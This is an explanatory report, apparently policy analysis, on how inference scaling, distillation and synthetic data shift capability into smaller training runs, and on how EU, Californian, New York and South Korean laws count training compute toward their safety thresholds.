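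Splitting a fixed token budget among ten separate attempts, again with credit for any success, also raised scores, most of all on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. It helped much less on software and mathematics, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. On mathematics, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. For such models, the simple formula for independent attempts poorly predicts performance with a large budget.

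The researchers used one simple scaffold for everything and call their results a lower bound. More specialised software might produce gains on HealthBench that theirs did not, or extend the rising curves further.

### Is DeepSeek-R1 an example?

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives DeepSeek's R1 as a real case of long reasoning making up for a smaller training run. The paper estimates that R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a third of the European threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

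The comparison does show that R1, trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, matched o1, which probably took more. If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, o1 took about ten times as much training compute as R1. But both models reason at length before they answer, and R1 did not make up for its smaller training run by using far more inference than o1, so something else must explain most of the tenfold difference.

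Better pretraining is one explanation. R1 started from DeepSeek's V3 model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as V3 but did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to improvements in V3's design.

R1 also had training that V3 lacked. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* describes four stages, including large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. According to *DeepSeek R1*, a summary of the model's development, this work took 147,000 chip-hours, including the experimental R1-Zero. V3's pretraining used 2,048 chips for 55 days, or 2.7 million chip-hours, so the extra stages added only about 5%. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining now looks too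 high.

Long reasoning helps R1, but reinforcement learning taught it to reason usefully, so inference alone doesn't explain the result. A fair test would compare one model, run with both short and long reasoning, with a second model that had more training. The gpt-oss data include such a comparison, in which the smaller model narrowed the gap on some tests and fell further behind on others.

Goemans and colleagues give another DeepSeek example. V3.2, a later model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. Here, at least, the two models did differ in token use. But the companies' training methods also differ, and beating a model on selected benchmarks is a weaker result than matching it overall.

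Caparelli Piochi adds that when reasoning models work as agents, total inference compute can far exceed training compute. This applies to all runs combined, since a single run uses far less compute than training. At 2 × 10^19 FLOP for a run of 100 million tokens, about 175,000 runs would equal R1's training compute.

### When the exchange pays

Suppose a developer can either train a model with 10^25 FLOP, or train one with 10^24 FLOP and have it generate more tokens on each task. The smaller training run uses 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the smaller model has about 90 billion parameters, so each extra token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The compute saved in training is therefore enough for about 4.5 × 10^13, or 45 trillion, extra tokens. Below that total, the smaller model uses less compute overall, provided that the extra tokens can bring it to the larger model's performance.

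| Extra tokens per task | Example | Tasks before the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | Hard exam question | 6 billion |
| 1.5 million | Long agent run | 30 million |
| 100 million | Largest budget in the institute's tests | 450,000 |

The 1.5 million extra tokens are the difference between Ruiloba Portilla's two token counts, but his appendix shows that these counts are totals for a whole benchmark run. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the extra inference is about 7,500 tokens per question, or fewer if the total includes repeat runs. On exam questions like these, the smaller model would keep its advantage for about 6 billion questions. The limit of 30 million tasks applies only if each task takes 1.5 million extra tokens.

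Each of the larger model's tokens takes more compute to generate, and counting them raises the numbers in the table by about a fifth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. That figure is long out of date, but at that rate 45 trillion tokens would be 15 months of output.

At the price DeepSeek paid for V3's pretraining, the training compute saved would cost about $18 million. At the same price per operation, 1.5 million extra tokens for one task cost about 60 cents. The real cost would be higher because inference uses chips less efficiently than training, but 1,000 such tasks would still cost thousands of dollars at most. The exchange suits users with few but high-stakes tasks, such as a mathematician looking for a proof or a company searching its own software for security flaws.

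A company with hundreds of millions of customers has good reason to keep training heavily, even when inference could replace some of the training. In Epoch AI's example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving customers. If ten times more training allows ten times less inference for the same quality, the developer can use 10 units on each and cut the total from 101 to 20. When the two trade off at this rate, total compute is lowest with a nearly even split, and other plausible rates don't change the split much.

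The calculation also assumes that the user pays for the training. Many people run models that other companies trained and released for anyone to download, so they only have to compare the cost of generating many tokens on a free model with the price of access to a better one.

Ord thinks that someone with a few important tasks might use 100,000 times more inference on them. But he argues that needing heavy inference limits a model's widespread use. If a model needs 100 times more inference to reach some level of ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so its immediate effect on the world is smaller. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do. Stealing a model would also be worth less to a thief who wanted to run it at scale, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. It might be worth more to a thief who needed help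 with a few dangerous tasks, since extra inference would make more models good enough for them.

He has become more cautious about the implications for regulation. In the first version of his paper, for Forethought in early 2025, he predicted that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds. In the GovAI version of October 2025, he changed this to "potentially undermine" and added that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute, because they benefit from inference too. The later data from Ruiloba Portilla support the milder wording.

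The price of inference is falling quickly, which makes heavy use practical for more people. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the total bill was about a third as large even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

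Cheaper inference does not necessarily favour models with little training, since larger models also get cheaper to run. But the amount of inference needed to match a given model changes as inference gets cheaper, so an exchange rate between training and inference compute measured in 2025 may be wrong by 2027. Epoch AI attributes part of the fall in inference costs so far to developers training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. It doubts that the fall can continue indefinitely, because very small models may never manage long and varied tasks well.

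## How do distillation and synthetic data move capability into smaller training runs?

Many small models that now reason with little compute learned to do so from a larger model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or internal predictions of a stronger model, the teacher. The student's training run can be small because most of the compute went into training the teacher. A threshold applied only to the student's run therefore leaves out much of what produced the student's abilities.

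### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A neural network that classifies pictures gives every possible label a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative. Given a photo of a BMW, a good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, a difference that the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

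Those probabilities are usually too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them with a temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for label i. Suppose the teacher scores BMW at 10, garbage truck at 4 and carrot at 0. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 4 they are 77%, 17% and 6%, and the student can learn from all three. Training then minimises

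loss = a × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − a) × (−log s)

The first term compares the teacher's softened probabilities (p) with the student's (q). The second is the ordinary training loss, where s is the student's probability for the correct label at a temperature of 1. The weight a is usually well above one half. A high temperature shrinks the corrections from the first term by a factor of about T², so the term is multiplied by T² to offset this.

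A student might also score BMW at 10 but swap the scores for the truck and the carrot. The second term is the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, but at a temperature of 4 the sum in the first term is 0.79 instead of 0.68, so training pushes the student to correct the mistake.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74.

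A language model treats the next token as the label, so a teacher can supply probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position in a text. The best-known early case is DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's BERT. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that it scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, against BERT's 79.5, so it kept 97% of BERT's performance. DistilBERT took about 720 GPU-hours to train. The paper compares this with 24,576 for RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained relative of BERT, and gives no figure for BERT itself. This comparison seems to be the source of the common claim, repeated in Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind, that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance for 3% of the training compute. The real saving was probably a good deal smaller.

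The 97% figure also overstates how much capability DistilBERT kept. ELMo, an older model, scored 68.7 on GLUE, so DistilBERT kept about three quarters of BERT's lead over it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about 50, DistilBERT scored 59.9 to BERT's 69.3. DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's layers copied into it, and without that copying it scored 3.7 points lower on GLUE.

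### Learning from written answers

A student can also learn from a teacher's text alone. The teacher writes answers to many questions, a program or another model discards the bad ones, and the student learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. A written token carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but the method works with any teacher whose answers the developer can collect.

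DeepSeek used distillation to make six student models from R1. According to *DeepSeek R1*, the company sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. It then added some general examples, bringing the dataset to 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek trained existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on this dataset, making two or three passes through the data.

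An intermediate version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples, so the table lists that version as the teacher. The last row shows a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | School mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | MATH | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
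|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (intermediate R1) | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The largest student in the table nearly matched its teacher in the mathematics contest and beat the model trained without a teacher on every test. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the 32-billion student needs far less memory and only about 14% less compute per token. The 14-billion student is a better trade-off, with less than half of R1's compute per token.

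Much of the research in 2026 concerns on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it token by token. The student therefore practices on its own mistakes, which would rarely appear in a teacher's polished answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites more than a dozen variants. Developers also use the method to train open-weight models, which anyone can download. One is Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose report, cited in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), names the method in its title. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes how to train one student on several teachers.

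### Synthetic data in pretraining

Developers can also put model-written text into pretraining. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Microsoft generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text and repeated it many times in the training data.

They had a model turn passages from web pages, books and code into exercises and worked solutions. For each question they had collected, they generated several answers. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. For the rest, they used the most common answer as the reference. A model then criticised and revised the drafts, and programs tested the code.

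Abdin and colleagues think models learn more easily from text written by a model than from human writing. A person may write the answer to a mathematics problem before the reasoning, an order that is hard to follow for a model that predicts one token at a time. A model writing text predicts each token from the ones before it.

Phi-4 outscored its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1 to 50.6) and MATH (80.4 to 74.6). This is partly because a student trained on the best of many checked answers learns from better work than the teacher's typical first attempt. But phi-4 also trained on tens of millions of human-written problems, and its developers found human questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

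### Where students fall short

Student models pick up skills more easily than facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Phi-4 also followed detailed instructions less reliably, scoring 63.0 to GPT-4o's 84.8. The same distinction between skills and facts appears in the title of a paper cited in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, "On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge".

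A model's skills can carry over to new problems. Microsoft tested phi-4 on American school mathematics contests held in November 2024, after it had finished collecting the training data, and the model beat much larger ones. Phi-4 could not have memorised the answers, though the contest problems resemble those it had practised.

In a harsher test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits used to train the student, so it learned about 3s only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits. The student got 877 of 1,010 test 3s right. Most of its errors came from scoring "3" too low in general, and correcting for that raised its accuracy on 3s to 98.6%. This second figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the correction that worked best on the test images. A student trained only on 7s and 8s still got 13.2% of the test digits wrong after the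 same kind of correction.

The R1 students have a milder version of the problem. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of their examples and science about 1%. The 32-billion student trailed its teacher by about 1 point in the mathematics contest and by almost 9 in science. It still gained in science, beating the model trained without a teacher by 7 points. The 1.5-billion student scored 33.8 on GPQA, where guessing would get 25. DeepSeek warns that nearly all the examples are single exchanges, which may limit the students' ability to hold longer conversations.

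A model's size also limits what it can learn. Ruiloba Portilla cites work on a critical size below which a model can't learn rare and complex tasks, even from unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity.

### What a student costs in total

A student's full compute includes the teacher's training, any reward models, the generation of examples, and the student's own training. The table gives estimates of these for phi-4 and for the 32-billion-parameter R1 student. The estimates are based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o and on the assumption that Alibaba pretrained the R1 student's base model on 10 trillion tokens, the same number as phi-4.

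| Compute (FLOP) | R1 student, 32 billion | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Reward models for the teacher | Under 5 × 10^20 | Not public |
| Generating the examples | About 6 × 10^21 | About 2 × 10^23 |
| Pretraining the student | About 2 × 10^24 | About 8 × 10^23 |
| Training on the teacher's answers | About 2 × 10^21 | Part of pretraining |

Pretraining used most of the compute behind both the teacher and the student. DeepSeek used roughly 2.7 million chip-hours to pretrain V3, R1's base model. Generating the examples with R1 took only 5,000 chip-hours, and training the student on them took perhaps 1,300 to 2,000. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, someone who already had R1 and the pretrained student could have done the distillation for about $14,000.

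The reward models are small here. DeepSeek trained two, on 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 labelled prompts. The figure in the table assumes that every text ran to the maximum length. DeepSeek used the reward models only in R1's last stage, after the intermediate version had written the examples for training the students. Companies that do more reinforcement learning on tasks without checkable answers probably use far more compute on reward models.

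Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that generating data for phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of that used in pretraining, which they call an extreme case. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that phi-4's training run took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips. That run used about a fiftieth of the compute that went into GPT-4o.

A teacher model's probabilities can take much more compute to produce than written answers. Meta trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4, released in 2025, with a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, while Maverick, the medium model, uses 17 billion. Assuming that training takes six operations per parameter for each token and prediction takes two, running a finished Behemoth over all of Maverick's training text would have taken more than five times as much compute as training Maverick.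 Meta instead used codistillation, in which the student learns while the teacher is still training, so both models can use the predictions the teacher already makes during its own training.

Even when all the compute has been added up, it is unclear how much of the teacher's training to count toward each student. DeepSeek made six students from one set of examples, and it would have trained the teacher, R1, without any of them. Counting all of the teacher's training toward every student counts the same compute six times. If none of it is counted, the 32-billion-parameter student appears to be an ordinary open model with 2 × 10^21 FLOP of further training, although it performs nearly as well as a model that took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Laws mostly leave out the teacher's training.

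### Inference during training

A developer can also have a model spend heavy inference on hard problems and train its successor on the results, the route that Ord's report for GovAI calls inference during training. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest success. Its training began with a network that knew nothing about Go and repeated three steps:

1. The network played 25,000 games against itself, using search to look many moves ahead.
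2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the results of the games, so it played better without searching.
3. The improved network guided the search in the next 25,000 games.

Within 36 hours the program had passed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It kept improving for 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. By the end, the network played at a professional level even without search.

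A language model would use long reasoning and repeated attempts in place of search. Ord thinks the method could relieve a shortage of training text and, if developers can repeat the cycle quickly, might also make capability rise much faster. A company could then go through many rounds before outsiders saw any of the resulting models. Like other uses of heavy inference, the method is best suited to mathematics and programming.

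DeepSeek went through one round of something like this. It trained the original pretrained model on selected answers from the intermediate version of R1. The new model scored 78.1 in the mathematics contest, against 74.0 for the intermediate version, and about 1 point higher on the programming test. The training examples also included other material, so selection may not explain the whole gain. DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo's tree search, but this went badly because text offers vastly more possible continuations than a board game, and the company found it hard to train a model to judge unfinished answers.

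One successful round doesn't show that the gains will continue. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory make the repeated cycle work for language models, although reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on data written by o1. He says it could fail because the gains might flatten quickly, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years.

Ruiloba Portilla looked for indirect signs and found that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given score had fallen about 73-fold a year. That estimate depends heavily on how the average is calculated and which models are included. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying group of models. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Even at 9-fold, examples that cost $1 million to generate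 would cost about $110,000 a year later.

He also found that models were getting smaller for their training compute. Compared with the size the Chinchilla recipe recommends, the typical model had shrunk by about 42% a year, and developers trained these smaller models on more text. Small models need less compute to generate text, which is as useful for serving customers as for producing training data, so both trends would probably have appeared without any such cycle. Ruiloba Portilla says that the preconditions for the cycle are in place but that his data can't show whether any laboratory is running it.

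### Disputes over distillation by outsiders

Since a student model can learn from text alone, a company can distil a rival's model by collecting its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation itself "widely used and legitimate" but objected to the breach of its terms. It also said that models made this way would probably lack Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

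Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, in a letter reported in June. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory (2026) naming the four companies that Anthropic had accused, along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

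If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. That is nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, but only about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to pretrain V3, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That much text could matter a great deal in post-training, but it couldn't replace a large pretraining run. The number of exchanges a company collected is also only loose evidence of how much its models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

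The agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation to train V3 and R1, but in *DeepSeek R1* the company says that it pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic text. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This account covers only pretraining, so it doesn't address whether DeepSeek used distillation in later stages. It does show that a model can learn from a rival's text without anyone intending it.

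Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common compression technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress, as quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Both sides have commercial and political reasons for their claims. They agree that distillation is a normal technique but disagree about who may use whose model as the teacher.

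## What do current laws count, and what do they leave out?

As of December 2026, the European Union, California and South Korea tie safety duties to training compute, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Whether such a law covers a student model that gets most of its ability from a teacher model depends on which operations the law counts as training.

### The triggers

| Law | Threshold (operations) | What counts | Revenue test | Main duties |
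|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Pretraining, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work to raise ability before deployment | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | $500 million a year for the safety framework | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
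| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | More than 10^26 | Defined largely as in California | $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | None | Assess and reduce risks, set up a system for handling incidents, send the results to the ministry |

The threshold of 10^26 training operations first appeared in American policy in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government about any model above it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

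California's legislators kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test. Any developer that trains a model above that threshold must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law explicitly covers reinforcement learning, the kind of training that grew fastest in 2024 and 2025, but does not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

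The bill that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 also covered any model made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law's definitions and revenue test closer to California's. Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

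South Korea's act took effect in January 2026. A government decree sets its training-compute threshold, so officials can change the number without going back to parliament. The decree also includes criteria on how advanced a system is and how much harm it could do, so a large training run alone does not bring a system under the rules. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

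The European threshold is ten times lower than the others, and only the European Commission has published detailed instructions for counting.

### How a model enters the European category

Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reprinted at ai-act-law.eu), a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can change this threshold without new legislation when algorithms or hardware improve.

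A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) asks them to estimate total training compute before pretraining begins. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep checking the total for as long as the model exists.

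A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been one of the largest in 2024. By rough estimates, the largest runs of 2026 are about fifty times bigger, so its developer could now reasonably argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while officials consider it. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk and not as proof that the model has none.

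A model below the 10^25 threshold can still have high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 allows officials to judge this with benchmarks and other technical tools. But the European Commission explained in its 2025 guidelines that, until it formally adopts such tests, developers have to notify it only on the basis of compute. In its online FAQ, the Commission says it does not expect developers below the threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

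Officials can designate a model on their own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what they should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which officials presume to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
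- the number of registered end-users

The list does not include inference compute. The closest items are test results and autonomy, because a model that does much better with long reasoning should score higher on tests if the testers allow enough tokens. The Commission says in its online answers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run agents. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

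Developers of models with systemic risk have had to meet their duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order safety measures, and make a company withdraw a model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

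### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an online copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, defines the total as the computation used in methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. An annex to the 2025 guidelines turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

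| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training another model whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a teacher, for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other helper models | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
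| Testing the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

Discarded samples can account for most of the compute used to produce synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. A developer who wants one correct solution for training needs 20 attempts on average, and must count the compute for all of them. So the European total includes the heavy inference that a company might use to produce training data for a successor model, but leaves out all inference by users after release.

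The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. DeepSeek, for example, could not know how much compute OpenAI had used to generate the answers that appeared in V3's web data.

A law that doesn't count exploratory research leaves out a great deal of compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 was about 45 times the estimated cost of a training run the size of GPT-4.5's, so final training runs were evidently a small part of that spending.

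In distillation, if a developer builds the student model from some of the teacher's parameters, the compute that trained those parameters counts towards the student's total. DistilBERT started with half of BERT's layers, so BERT's training would count under these rules. If the student learns only from text the teacher generates, the teacher's training does not count. In its online answers, the Commission repeats this for synthetic data. It counts the compute used to generate private data, but not the compute used to train the "parent model".

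The rules are less clear about distillation from a teacher's probabilities. A finished teacher has to process the student's training text to produce these probabilities, and this compute contributes to the student's ability, so the general rule seems to count it. For Llama 4 Maverick, it would have been more than five times the compute used to train Maverick itself. Meta avoided this extra compute through codistillation, which reuses predictions from the teacher's own training, and the Commission does not count that training. On this reading, Maverick's total would have been about six times as high if Meta had distilled from a finished teacher, though the student might have been much the same.

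The exception covers the compute used to train a reward model. But a developer also has to run the model to score each answer during reinforcement learning, and that compute appears to fall under the general rule.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, mostly concern other parts of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises them as postponing duties for high-risk systems, banning AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, and simplifying paperwork for smaller firms.

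### Two ways of measuring

The Commission accepts any method that gives an estimate accurate to within 30%, and describes two. A developer can start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × average utilisation

Or the developer can start from the model, using the usual approximation for language models of 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The two methods can give quite different results, as they do for DeepSeek's V3. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the second method. The first method uses the hardware, which was 2,048 chips running for 55 days, each with a peak speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 50% utilisation, the figure the Commission assumes in its own examples, the result is about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, some 45% higher. A developer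 who uses the hardware method therefore has to measure utilisation rather than assume it.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers. A training run therefore has the same total under the AI Act whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers, although the 8-bit run needs much less hardware. American officials do account for length when they measure chips, since Total Processing Performance multiplies speed by bit length.

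### A worked count

In a hypothetical case, a developer pretrains a student model, has a larger teacher model write private training examples for it, and then applies reinforcement learning using a reward model.

| Compute | FLOP | Under the Commission's guidelines | Counting everything upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
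| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Training the reward model | 0.5 × 10^24 | – | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^25 | – | 6 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 8 × 10^24 | 6.85 × 10^25 |

Under the Commission's rules, the student is 20% below the threshold. Counting everything upstream would put it at almost seven times the threshold. The teacher accounts for 88% of that larger total, while adding only the reward model would bring the student to just 8.5 × 10^24. Attributing just 4% of the teacher's training to this student would put it over the threshold, so a regulator who wanted to count teachers would have to decide how to divide a teacher's training compute among its students.

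The student is so close to the limit that smaller changes to the example could also put it over. The developer's estimate may be off by 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith might really have used 1.04 × 10^25. If the developer doubled the reinforcement learning a few months after release, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission expects developers to watch for such increases throughout a model's life, but a developer might dispute this because Recital 111 mentions only work done before deployment.

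The student's developer still has some duties under EU law. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. For this purpose, it counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The developer must document the model, help companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the model under an open licence and does not charge for it, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary. It does not have to test for dangerous abilities, assess systemic risks or report serious incidents. Above the systemic-risk threshold, it would have to do all three and would lose the exemptions for open models.

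In California, where the threshold is 10^26 operations, every method of counting would give the same result. The student's pretraining and reinforcement learning come to 7 × 10^24 operations, and both its full upstream total and the teacher's total are below 10^26. For a family of models this size, the choice of threshold matters more than the rules for counting.

### Is the teacher itself covered?

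At 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the invented teacher is well above the European threshold. If its developer offers it to customers in the EU, the safety duties apply in full. If it belongs to another company, as GPT-4o did when Microsoft used it to train phi-4, the duties fall on that company.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a teacher that never leaves the developer's computers. The Act applies to models on the European market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer could argue that making training data is development. But the Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service it supplies to others. A teacher that generated much of a commercial student's training data arguably fits that description. Recital 97 adds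 that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even where other internal models are exempt.

Together, these passages suggest that the Commission would consider such a teacher model covered, at least when the student model is on sale in Europe. The Commission has not published an example about teacher models, and no court has ruled on the question.

Covering the teacher would not fully make up for leaving out the student. The teacher's developer would have to evaluate the teacher and protect it from theft, but nobody would have to test the student, which is the model people use. Testing the teacher would probably reveal most of the skills the student could have learned, but not whether the student kept the teacher's safeguards.

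Only some smaller versions of a covered model remain covered, although some summaries of the guidelines give the impression that all of them do. The Commission defines a model broadly, as everything that one developer makes from the same large pretraining run. A smaller version made by removing parameters from a covered model and training it further would normally count as the same model. The invented student had its own pretraining run, so it appears to be a separate model with a separate total.

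### When another company does the later training

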